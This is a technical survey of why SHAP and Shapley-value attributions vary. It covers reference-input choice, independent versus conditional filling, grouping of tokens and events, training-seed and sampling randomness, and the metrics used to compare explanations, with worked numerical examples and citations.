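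Ordinary training does little to constrain how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs, such as a row of padding tokens. After retraining, a model can give the same output as before for every real review but a different output for the padding row. If that row is the reference input, the shares SHAP assigns within a review will change even though the model's outputs on real reviews have not.

The choice of reference values can even reverse the sign of an input's share. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, consider the function $(p-2)(q-3)$ at $p=3$, $q=4$, where the output is 1. If the reference values are 2 for $p$ and 3 for $q$, the output is 0 unless both inputs are present, and each gets a share of 0.5. If both reference values are 1, the output is 2 with neither input present, −2 with $p$ alone and −1 with $q$ alone,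 so the shares are −1 for $p$ and 0 for $q$. Ren and colleagues regard the first reference as correct because it explains the function with a single interaction. That is a preference for simplicity, and someone who wants to know how the output differs from a typical case could reasonably choose another reference. By their own measure, average values did better than zeros on images of handwritten digits and worse on colour photographs.

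An average reference also cannot reveal how sensitive a model is to a feature that is constant in the data. Bento and colleagues found two features in the fraud data with a share of zero in every sequence. Both turned out to be constant throughout the data. TimeSHAP's average reference for these features was therefore identical to the input, so their shares would have been zero however strongly the model reacted to other values.

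Some comparisons find that the choice matters little. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared attention masking with random tokens on the overall quality of the explanations, and reports almost no difference on Mistral 7B and a slight one on the older GPT-2. However, two sets of shares can score equally well and still disagree about a given word.

Those quality scores also depend on the method used to remove parts of the input. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces missing parts of a signal with realistic generated ones. On synthetic signals, the method scored 0.87 for faithfulness when the test also filled removed regions this way, but −0.18 when the test used a neutral filler. On heartbeat recordings, the scores were 0.83 and 0.37. A score may thus be high mainly because the explanation and the test fill gaps in the same way.

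### Independent or conditional filling

Behind these practical choices lies a dispute about what absence should mean. Independent filling draws the absent players' values from the background without regard to the players that are present. Conditional filling draws only values that are plausible given those players. With $x_S$ for the present values and $X$ for a random input, the value functions are

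$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Researchers also call them interventional (or marginal) and observational. They agree if the players are statistically independent, but words and successive events are not.

The argument for independent filling is that it describes the model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model whose output is $x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Say they match 90% of the time, and both are 1 in the input. Independent filling gives $x_2$ no credit, as it should, because the model does not use it. With conditional filling, knowing $x_2$ alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so $x_2$ gets 0.2 of the credit and $x_1$ only 0.3. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum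 for the objection that conditional filling confuses association with causation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared the practical value of the two approaches on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by share and set the top ones, up to ten, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. The test favoured independent filling because the model was linear in its log-odds. In such a model, a feature's share under independent filling is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

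The argument for conditional filling is that independent filling evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as a two-metre-tall toddler. Two models can give different outputs on these inputs even if their outputs match on every realistic one. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, give an example in which $x_1$ is always twice $x_2$, as when two columns hold the same price in different currencies. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ then both return $21x_2$. For the input $(2,1)$ and background means of zero, independent filling gives the two features shares of 20 and 1 in the first model, and 2 and 19 in the second. Conditional filling gives each feature 10.5 in both models.

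If retraining replaced the first model with the second, an analyst using independent filling would see the main driver of the prediction change completely, yet no user could observe a difference. The problem extends beyond linear models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for a class of step functions whose data lie on a diagonal, changing a function only away from the data can produce any desired SHAP values.

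Conditional filling also has a weakness, because its shares depend on correlations in the data. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the share of $x_2$ falls from 0.2 to 0 if the two features become uncorrelated, even if the model and the input stay the same. So attributions can change without a change in behaviour. Under independent filling, the change can reflect the model's response to impossible inputs, and under conditional filling it can reflect a change in how the features are related.

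Conditional filling is also hard to do, because few rows may match the values present. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model $10x_2$ and an unrelated feature $x_1$. In a sample of 100 rows, only the row to be explained has $x_1=5$, and its output is 10. Estimating from matching rows makes $x_1=5$ appear to predict an output of 10 and gives $x_1$ a share of 5, when the correct share is 0. Smoothing over similar rows reduces this error but introduces another error that more data may not remove.

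Learned generators have the same difficulty. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) tested ten attribution methods on synthetic movement data with exactly computable shares. Generated fills improved the explanations only when the generator modelled the data accurately. In text, a good generator creates another problem. If it replaces "excellent" with "superb" in a glowing review, the marginal contribution of "excellent" nearly vanishes, and the surrounding words receive part of the credit.

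Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice between independent and conditional filling should depend on the question being asked. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model computes, so independent filling is suitable. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the data than about any one model, so conditional filling is more suitable. In their simulation, with 40 causal genes among 1,000, conditional filling recovered more of the causal genes from a sparse linear model. Conditional filling can also expose indirect dependence. It gave body mass index some of the attribution in a mortality model that did not use it, because the index correlated with features that the model did use. The same could happen with a protected attribute that a developer left out.

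Independent filling has an advantage when checking whether a deployed model has changed, because it keeps the data's correlations out of the calculation as long as the background stays fixed. An alarming share of the attribution should then prompt a check of the model's outputs on real inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that restricts independent filling to realistic inputs, which requires a reliable way to recognise them.

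Software often makes the choice by default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, SHAP's method for decision trees, use independent filling, while the shapr package offers many conditional estimators. How easy an explanation is to read doesn't indicate which method is right. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every absent feature separately, which produces even more impossible inputs.

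### Grouping and the target value

Merging tokens or events into larger players reduces the sampling needed, but it also changes the Shapley values being estimated. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three events are all present and 0 otherwise. Each event gets a share of 1/3. If the analyst merges the first two events into one player, that player gets 1/2 and the third event's share rises to 1/2, even though the model, the input and the reference input are unchanged.

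Shapley values split each interaction equally among its players. Merging players into a group can therefore change other players' shares only if an interaction joins two or more group members to an outside player. The group then counts as one player, so that interaction is split fewer ways. Owen values avoid part of this problem, and Menadjiev and colleagues use them so that the shares of a region's features add up to the region's share in the game between regions.

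TimeSHAP's pruning is a widely cited form of grouping. It rests on the idea that old events usually matter little to a fraud score, and it works as follows:

1. Split the history into the latest event and everything before it.
2. Treat the two parts as two players and compute their exact Shapley values, which takes only four coalitions.
3. If the older part's share is smaller in size than a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.
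4. Merge the older part into one player, keep each later event as its own player, and run KernelSHAP.

The output with both parts present doesn't change from split to split, and neither does the output with both absent, so each step needs only two new evaluations. A history of 139 events needs at most 278 of these, compared with the limit of 32,000 coalitions that Bento and colleagues then set for KernelSHAP.

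They tested pruning on 1,000 sequences the model had flagged as fraud, with a median length of 138.5 events. For each tolerance, they ran TimeSHAP ten times and computed the relative standard deviation of the shares (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

| | Unpruned | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.025 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of players | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
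| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The measure exaggerates instability where mean shares are near zero. An event with a mean share of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.002 scores 2, although it would not mislead any analyst, while one with a mean of 0.28, the average for the latest transaction, and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores only 0.07. Pruning merges the events more than five steps back, which had average shares around zero, so part of the improvement may come from dropping these harmless near-zero shares from the calculation.

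Another part comes from sequences that became short enough to need no sampling. If those had no variation and the reported figure is an average over sequences, the variation among sequences that still needed sampling averaged about 1.9 before pruning and 2.4 at a tolerance of 0.025. The second group contains only the sequences that still had long influential histories after pruning, so the higher average does not mean that pruning made any estimate worse. But the test does not show that pruning makes the shares more stable for those sequences.

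Pruning can also hide events that matter. If one old event raises the score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their joint share is zero and the algorithm merges them. The cut-off also depends on the model. After retraining, the same history may keep 12 separate events instead of 9, so the two explanations divide the output among different players. Someone comparing model versions should first set the same grouping of events for both.

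TimeSHAP groups cells even more heavily. It keeps a cell separate only if both its feature and its event are important, and merges the rest into a few blocks. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, with 60 events and 10 features, two important events and three important features leave 13 players instead of 600. TimeSHAP selects the important events and features by their estimated shares, so an event close to the threshold can be a separate player in one run but not in the next.

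### Choosing the groups

WindowSHAP groups neighbouring time points into windows, either of fixed length or split adaptively. Researchers disagree about whether the placement of the boundaries matters. Huang and colleagues argue that equal windows can cut a meaningful pattern in two or merge unrelated ones, so they place the boundaries using typical patterns learned from the data.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight segmentation methods on five datasets, with four classifiers and series of 150 to 4,767 time points. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method did, and segments of equal length usually did at least as well as those from more elaborate methods. The clearest exception was a set of stellar brightness records, on which three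 methods produced very uneven segments. With one classifier, these three did better or worse than the others depending on how the test replaced the removed points. Zero and average reference inputs mostly scored about the same.

They also found an error that is easy to make when displaying results. If a segment of 100 points has a share of 0.2 and the software assigns 0.2 to every point, the values add up to 20 instead of 0.2. Dividing the share by the segment's length restores the correct sum, and this improved the scores for uneven segments.

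Papillon and colleagues also conclude that how players are grouped matters more than which fill is used. Both studies measured the quality of explanations, not how closely repeated runs agree.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) comes closer to measuring stability. Its method groups statistically dependent variables and divides each group's timeline where its distribution shifts. This cut the number of players by 95% to 99.7%, in the largest case from 12,000 cells of a heart recording to about 32 players. Kim and Park took one sample from each of four datasets, changed the background ten times and compared the resulting importance maps by cosine similarity. Their method was consistently stable, WindowSHAP was fairly stable, TimeSHAP's stability varied by dataset, and KernelSHAP on single cells was the most sensitive to the background.

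Four samples are too few to rank the methods, and the background may not explain the differences. Kim and Park filled absent cells with feature averages computed from up to 3,000 training rows. If each of the ten backgrounds was that large, the averages would have moved by only about 2% of a standard deviation, by the square-root rule. All the methods were allowed the same number of model calls, so KernelSHAP had far fewer per player, and sampling error could account for much of its variation. Cosine similarity also ignores overall scale and would remain 1 if every share halved.

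Coarse groups also make maps look stable because fewer values can vary independently. To compare methods, Kim and Park spread each player's share evenly over its cells, so a large block has one such value, whereas the same cells treated as separate players would have hundreds. The even spread is a display convention and does not show that the cells contributed equally.

Grouping removes the detail inside each group. If "not good" is treated as a single player with a share of −0.4, the share doesn't show that "not" accounts for the drop. A window of 20 logins and transfers with a share of 0.3 could contain one decisive transfer or 20 events that each contribute a little, and a share near zero could result from two strong effects that cancel. Losing this detail is harmless if the parts mean nothing on their own, like the digits of an age, but serious if the analyst needs to know which event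 to investigate.

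## Randomness in training and in the model's output

An attribution can change even when the reference input and the players are fixed, because the model itself varies. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two training runs on the same data produce different functions. A language model that samples its answer can also return different outputs for the same input.

### Retrained models that predict alike

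Developers often adapt a pretrained language model to a task by fine-tuning, a short second stage of training. A random seed sets the initial weights of the new output layers, the order of the training texts and which units the training procedure switches off at each step. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to tell news articles from opinion pieces, using 200 seeds. They selected the 100 models closest in accuracy, all between 95.0% and 95.7%, and explained the models' classifications of two short texts. The correlation between models' token scores was only 0.13 on one text and 0.38 on the other. On one news article, two of the models put most weight on punctuation and conjunctions, while a third put it on nouns such as "government" and "European Union".

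The scores came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, as DeepLIFT does. LRP is deterministic, so sampling error cannot explain the disagreement.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, investigated what makes this variation larger or smaller. They fine-tuned 200 models per dataset, selected models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all the selected models labelled the same way. Their stability score correlates each model's LRP scores with the average of the other models' scores. It is higher than the correlation between two single models because averaging cancels much of the noise. If every pair of models correlates at $\rho$, the score approaches $\sqrt\rho$, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of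 about 0.5.

Context had the smallest effect. Models that learned to tell sentences containing "John" from the same sentences containing "James" had almost perfectly stable explanations, and shuffling the words made them slightly less stable. The class being explained mattered more. When a random word replaced "James", the second class no longer had its own marker, and its stability score fell to about 0.7. The evidence for that class was the absence of "John", but LRP, like SHAP over tokens, can only score words that are present.

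The largest gap in stability was between two real tasks, sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and sorting French news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts gave more stable explanations because their vocabulary separates the classes more clearly. But the tasks also differed in language and average length (148 tokens against 339), so this comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

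Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested KernelSHAP on pairs of classifiers trained identically except for the initial weights of their output layers. They used BERT and three related models on four datasets. The two models in a pair gave the same label to 88% to 98% of texts. For those texts, the researchers compared the quarter of tokens that each explanation ranked highest. The overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) averaged between 0.50 and 0.75 depending on the pair, while chance would give about 0.14. Across all pairs the average was 0.65, against 0.29 when one of the two models had untrained output layers, so the attributions did reflect what the models had learned.

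Part of the remaining disagreement is probably sampling error. Zafar and colleagues used about 2,000 coalitions per text and did not report repeat runs on the same model. At a similar budget, Yang and colleagues found that two explanations of the same Yelp review by the same model shared only about half of their top five tokens. Separating sampling error from the effect of the training seed requires varying the training seed and the explainer's seed independently.

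Attributions seem to be somewhat more stable when they are computed for larger units of input, such as sentences instead of tokens. In *More Than Words* (2021), sentence-level attributions were more robust to a change of initial weights than token-level ones in 8 of 12 comparisons. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical between two models in 53% of cases. However, an exact match is easier with sentences because a review has far fewer sentences than tokens.

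### The same comparison with the explainer held fixed

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, removed much of the sampling error from their comparison of models. They trained 100 networks per dataset on credit and insurance records, changing only the seed, and explained the predictions for 1,000 people. They used the same sampled coalitions and the same 100 background rows for every model, so two models with identical outputs would have received identical attributions. Their estimator is linear in the model's output, so the difference between two models' attributions estimates the Shapley values of the difference between their outputs. The sampling error in that estimate is small if the outputs differ little.

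They also compared the best 3% of models from a wider search over model types and training settings. The table gives the probability that two models disagree, averaged over people and pairs of models.

| Models compared | Disagreement | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed only | Different top three features or signs | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Different seed only | A top-five feature has the opposite sign | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
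| Best models from the search | Different top three features or signs | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Best models from the search | A top-five feature has the opposite sign | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The top-three measure is strict because it counts a swap between nearly tied features in third and fourth place as a change. A reversed sign is more serious, but it was much rarer when only the seed changed. The choice of reference mattered here too, as all six seed-only figures were higher when the average applicant was the only reference input.

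Agreement between the models' predictions was almost uncorrelated with agreement between their explanations on two of the datasets, and the correlation was weak to moderate on the third.

Developers usually retrain on new data as well. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, retrained small networks for tabular data from the same initial weights after adding slight noise to the training data. On a loan dataset with 23 features, KernelSHAP gave the same top three features with the same signs before and after retraining in 19% of cases. Plain gradients did so in 7%, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, in 90%. The apparent stability of explanations under the same kind of retraining therefore depends heavily on the explanation method.

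Meyer and colleagues recommend smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and fine-tuning the old model instead of training from scratch. On life-expectancy data, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.01 cut the average change in gradients after retraining from 0.295 to 0.003. Some of that reduction may be due to smaller gradients, but agreement on the top features also improved.

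### What a difference between retrained models means

If the exact Shapley values of two models differ, their outputs must differ for at least one coalition. If no output differs by more than $\delta$, no Shapley value can differ by more than $2\delta$, because each marginal contribution is the difference between two outputs and the weights add up to 1. LRP gives no such guarantee, because its scores depend on the internal layers. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive different LRP scores, so the French results may overstate how differently the models behave.

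The outputs may differ only on inputs that never occur in use. Suppose that in the "not good" example, retraining changes only the score of the one-word review "not", from 0.4 to 0.2. The share of "good" then triples from 0.05 to 0.15, and that of "not" falls from −0.45 to −0.55, even though nobody is likely to write that review. Zafar and colleagues also name unrealistic masked inputs as a possible cause of their results.

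They also suggest redundancy in the input. If a review contains both "superb" and "loved", one model may rely on the first word and another on the second. The models agree on this review but could disagree on a real review that contains only one of the words. The difference in attributions would then indicate a difference in predictions that users could encounter.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class classifier, one can construct another that gives every input the same label but has arbitrarily different gradients everywhere except close to the decision boundary. It concludes that inconsistent attributions suggest the models reach the same predictions by different processes. On this view, the inconsistency reflects a real difference between the models. Brunet and colleagues similarly note that a faithful explanation ought to change when the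 function changes.

They also give the case for treating differences between seeds as noise. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that their existing lines of credit counted against them, even though a model trained with another seed would have counted these in their favour. The data give no reason to prefer either model, and the next retraining may reverse the advice. Bogaert and colleagues worry similarly that in automated legal judgments, picking one of many equally supported explanations would be partly arbitrary. They want developers to describe how explanations are distributed across seeds.

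These arguments are about different claims. Other seeds don't affect whether age raised this model's score, because that claim is about a single function. They do matter to the claim that age is a sign of fraud, since an attribution that changes sign with the seed is poor evidence for a claim about the world. When an analyst compares two versions of a model, a change in the exact shares is real, but if a new seed alone produces changes of that size, the change is not evidence of an effect of the new training data.

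### Random output and its added variance

When a language model samples its answer and software converts that answer into a number, such as a quality score, the value function becomes a random variable. *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (Heese, Mücke et al., 2023) defines the Shapley value in this case as the expected marginal contribution. If the noise averages to zero, this equals the ordinary Shapley value of the expected output, so it satisfies all four Shapley properties. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) instead defines the attribution itself as a random variable, so its spread is part of the explanation.

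Let $v(S)$ now stand for the expected output and $\tau^2$ for the variance of a single draw, taken to be the same for every coalition. The average of $r$ independent draws has variance $\tau^2/r$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such averages, so the noise adds $2\tau^2/r$ to its variance. With $m$ random orderings and fresh draws in each,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_i^2+\frac{2\tau^2}{r}\right).$$

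For "good" in "not good", $\sigma_i=0.35$, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 49 orderings if the model's output has no noise. If each output has a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes 81 orderings with one draw per coalition. With four draws it takes 57, but each ordering needs four times as many model calls, so the total equals that of 228 single-draw orderings. For a fixed number of model calls, sampling more orderings is therefore better than repeating each coalition.

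The noise can also add far more variance than the differences between coalitions do. In a 12-feature example, Heese and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the value function. This added 0.0002 to the variance of each marginal contribution, at least four times the variance that any feature had without noise.

When there are few enough players to evaluate every coalition, repeating the draws is the only way to reduce the noise. If the software evaluates each coalition $r$ times and uses the same average wherever that coalition appears in the formula,

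$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{2\tau^2}{rL^2}\sum_{s=0}^{L-1}\frac{1}{\binom{L-1}{s}}.$$

For eight players this is $0.076\,\tau^2/r$. About four fifths of it comes from four coalitions (the empty one, the player alone, everyone except the player, and the full one), so extra draws are most useful there.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) measured this kind of noise. GPT-4o summarised subsets of Amazon reviews and then scored each summary from 0 to 10. Repeated scores for the same subset had an average variance of 0.25, with 53% of it coming from the summary and 47% from the scoring. The output was not fully repeatable even with the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, set to zero.

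With the summaries fixed, scoring each one four times instead of once reduced the variance of the Shapley values from about 0.25 to 0.05, close to the fourfold reduction that the formula predicts. However, the starting variance was about ten times what the formula gives for the measured scoring noise. The errors for different coalitions may have been correlated, perhaps because a single prompt can include several summaries to score.

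The main experiments in *Fair Document Valuation* use one summary per subset and average four scores of that summary. By the figures above, averaging lowers the variance of a subset's score only from 0.25 to 0.16, because repeated scoring cannot average out the randomness in the summary. The "exact" Shapley values are exact for that set of summaries.

### Storing or fixing the output

Naudot and colleagues determined which Shapley properties, excluding linearity, hold for four ways of computing attributions for a language model. The sliding-window variant computes attributions for a few neighbouring features at a time while keeping all the others present, then averages over the windows. Leave-one-out defines a feature's attribution as the drop in output when that feature is removed.

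| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy property |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, new draw at every use | No | Yes | Yes |
| All coalitions, stored outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails when the model's output is drawn anew each time it is used, because the sum of the shares both adds and subtracts the output for each intermediate coalition, and two separate draws don't cancel. Permutation sampling avoids this if it uses each output for both neighbouring steps of an ordering. The sliding window and leave-one-out fail for reasons unrelated to randomness. For example, if the output is 1 only when two features are both present, leave-one-out gives each of them 1, for a total of 2.

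Symmetry and the dummy property hold only conditionally. Naudot and colleagues guarantee a feature a share of zero if the observed outputs with and without it are the same for every coalition. Sampled answers rarely meet this condition, so a symptom that has no effect on a model's diagnosis can still get a non-zero share. Storing the outputs doesn't prevent this, because the coalitions with and without the symptom still have separate draws.

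Naudot and colleagues warn that storing outputs can make the model look less random than it is in use. They also note that averaging repeated draws reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency if the software makes new draws each time it uses a coalition's value. Storing the average of $r$ draws for each coalition reduces the noise and restores efficiency, but takes $r$ times as much computation.

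Their experiments with GPT-4.1-mini contain another source of randomness. The value of a coalition is the similarity between the model's answer to that coalition and its answer to the full prompt, which is also sampled at random. If the full prompt produces a different diagnosis on the next run, the values of all the coalitions change together, and sampling more answers for the other coalitions cannot average this out.

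Software can avoid sampling answers by fixing one answer and using the probability that the model assigns to it under each coalition. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the shares explain only that answer, even if the model would usually give another. If the software reuses stored outputs, rerunning the calculation returns the same shares, as it does with a fixed random seed. To see how much the shares depend on the draws, the analyst has to clear the stored outputs and sample again.

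## Measuring how far two explanations of one prediction differ

Running an explainer twice on one prediction produces two lists of shares. Whether they count as the same explanation depends on the measure used to compare them, and common measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model's output for a history of six events is 0.55 above its output for the reference input, and three runs of the explainer divide this difference among the events as follows.

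| Event | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.092 |
| C | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| E | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.089 |
| F | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.088 |

No share changes by more than 0.004 between the first two runs, but B drops from second place to last. In the third run, A's share has fallen by two thirds, but the order is the same as in the first run.

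| Measure | First and second run | First and third run |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (0 = identical) | 0.006 | 0.219 |
| Spearman rank correlation (1 = same order) | −0.14 | 1 |
| Events shared by the top three | 1 | 3 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ (1 = same order) | 0.85 | 1 |

### The four measures

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the shares:

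$$\lVert\hat\phi-\hat\phi'\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi'_i)^2}.$$

The Euclidean distance between two explanations measures how much the shares changed, but not which players gained or lost. A change of 0.05 in one player's share gives the same distance as changes of 0.01 in 25 players' shares. The distance also grows with the number of players, $L$. If the shares have independent errors, each with standard error $s$, two runs lie about $s\sqrt{2L}$ apart. For $s=0.01$, that is 0.04 with 10 players and 0.45 with 1,000.

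Spearman's rank correlation uses only the players' positions. With $d_i$ for the difference between player $i$'s two ranks, and no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{L(L^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation gives every position in the ranking equal weight, so on a long input the many features with SHAP values near zero can dominate it. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained each of their models 100 times to predict whether a shipment goes by air. For the first 20 runs, they ranked 47 features by average absolute SHAP value. The linear model's ranking was the most stable across all features, with a correlation of 0.92 between runs, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. The tree ensembles were the most stable for the top five features, but noise among their unimportant features had lowered their overall correlation.

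The correlation can also overstate how well two explanations agree. When Balfaqih and Arief compared different types of model, the correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, even though the models' top-five feature sets had an average overlap of only 0.44. The correlations were high mostly because the same features barely mattered across models.

Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is the fraction of item pairs that two lists rank in the same order minus the fraction they rank in opposite orders. Its values are not interchangeable with Spearman's. For the same SHAP rankings of network-traffic features, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 and Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.83.

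Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-ranked players in each explanation and ignores the rest. Some researchers divide the number of shared players by $k$. Others use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared players by the number that appear in either set. If two top-three sets share two players, the first measure gives 0.67 and the second gives 0.5. The overlap expected by chance depends on the length of the input, since two random sets of three share 1.1 players on average when there are 8 to choose from, but only 0.09 when there are 100.

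Overlap also ignores the order within the top $k$. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a stricter score that counts only players in the same position in both lists. This score can exaggerate a small change. If the fifth of five players moves to first place and pushes the others down by one, the score is zero even though the set is unchanged. The paper also defines a version that requires matching signs. Rankings usually go by absolute size, so a share that changes from +0.05 to −0.05 keeps its place.

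Rank-biased overlap (RBO) replaces the single cut-off with a weighted average over all depths. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, devised it for lists that may be incomplete or have only some items in common, such as search results. If $A_d$ is the fraction of the top $d$ players that the two lists share, then

$$\text{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}A_d\,p^d.$$

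The persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall with depth. Swapping the top two players in otherwise identical lists lowers the score from 1 to $p$. That could be 0.9 or 0.5, so a score means little unless the writer also gives $p$. With $p=0.9$, swapping the third and fourth players lowers the score only to 0.97. Amazon's service for monitoring deployed models uses a different top-weighted ranking score.

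Every ranking also needs a rule for ties. Corsi and Urbano (2024) found in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that breaking ties by a fixed label inflates the score, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. KernelSHAP's lasso penalty can create many ties by setting shares to exactly zero. If the software lists those tokens in reading order, that order alone can make two explanations look similar over most of their length.

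### Small gaps and noisy order

Whether two players swap places depends on the gap between their shares relative to the noise. Suppose their exact shares differ by $\Delta$ and each attribution has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error $s$. One run puts them in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a gap of 0.001 and a standard error of 0.002 this is 36%, and two runs disagree about the order 46% of the time. If the gap is 0.01, the order is almost never wrong. Getting the error rate for the smaller gap down to 5% would take about 22 times as many samples.

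Longer inputs make small gaps between shares more common. If the shares of $L$ players add up to a fixed total $T$ and are evenly spaced between zero and twice the average, neighbouring shares are about $2T/L^2$ apart. Going from 20 to 200 players makes these gaps about a hundred times smaller.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) saw a similar effect in simulations. They estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution from repeated runs, then find how far down the ranking, starting from the top, these distributions stay clearly separate. This reliable section got shorter when they put more features into the same range of importance. On two real tabular datasets, 50 SHAP runs gave nearly identical attributions. On two others, the distributions tended to overlap more among the less important features.

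### Five explanations of each prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared the measures on real predictions in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a multilayer perceptron and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. They explained each test prediction five times, drawing a new random sample of 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

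Training and explanation used separate seeds, so each source of randomness could be varied on its own. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than 1,000 rows each. Rerunning the explainer caused more on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, which have about 45,000 rows each. The table shows how often two KernelSHAP runs on the same trained FT-Transformer disagreed.

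| Dataset | Features | Euclidean distance above baseline | Top-three overlap worse than baseline | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | about 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | about 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | about 0% | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | about 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

The baselines are meant to show how much disagreement is large. For Euclidean distance, Hwang and colleagues imagine splitting a total of $T$ among the features at random, twice. On average, a fraction $\rho$ goes to a top group of $r$ features, about a third of them, and the features within each group get equal parts. Feature $i$'s average fraction $c_i$ is therefore $\rho/r$ in the top group and $(1-\rho)/(L-r)$ outside it. The expected squared distance between the two splits is

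$$2T^2\,\frac{1-\sum_i c_i^2}{\kappa+1},$$

where a higher $\kappa$ keeps each split closer to the average one. They set $T=0.4$ for every dataset, varied $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, and used the square root of the smallest result as the threshold. This works out at 0.12 to 0.13, depending on the number of features.

For rankings, the baseline compares two noisy copies of one ranking. Each pair of features that is out of order multiplies a copy's probability by a factor $q$, with $q$ ranging from 0.3 to 0.5. The resulting threshold for the top three features on German Credit was a Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) of 0.298. Replacing one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5, which is above the threshold on German Credit and on all the other datasets. The top-three column therefore shows how often the two sets differed at all.

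The contrast between 0% and 49% is therefore due in large part to the thresholds. The ranking threshold counts every change, while the Euclidean distance threshold is hard to reach when the shares are small. If a borrower's shares were all positive and added up to 0.08, even moving the whole amount from one feature to another would produce a distance of only 0.11. An analyst who set a lower distance threshold for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers fall seriously behind on payments, could have found many more large distances.

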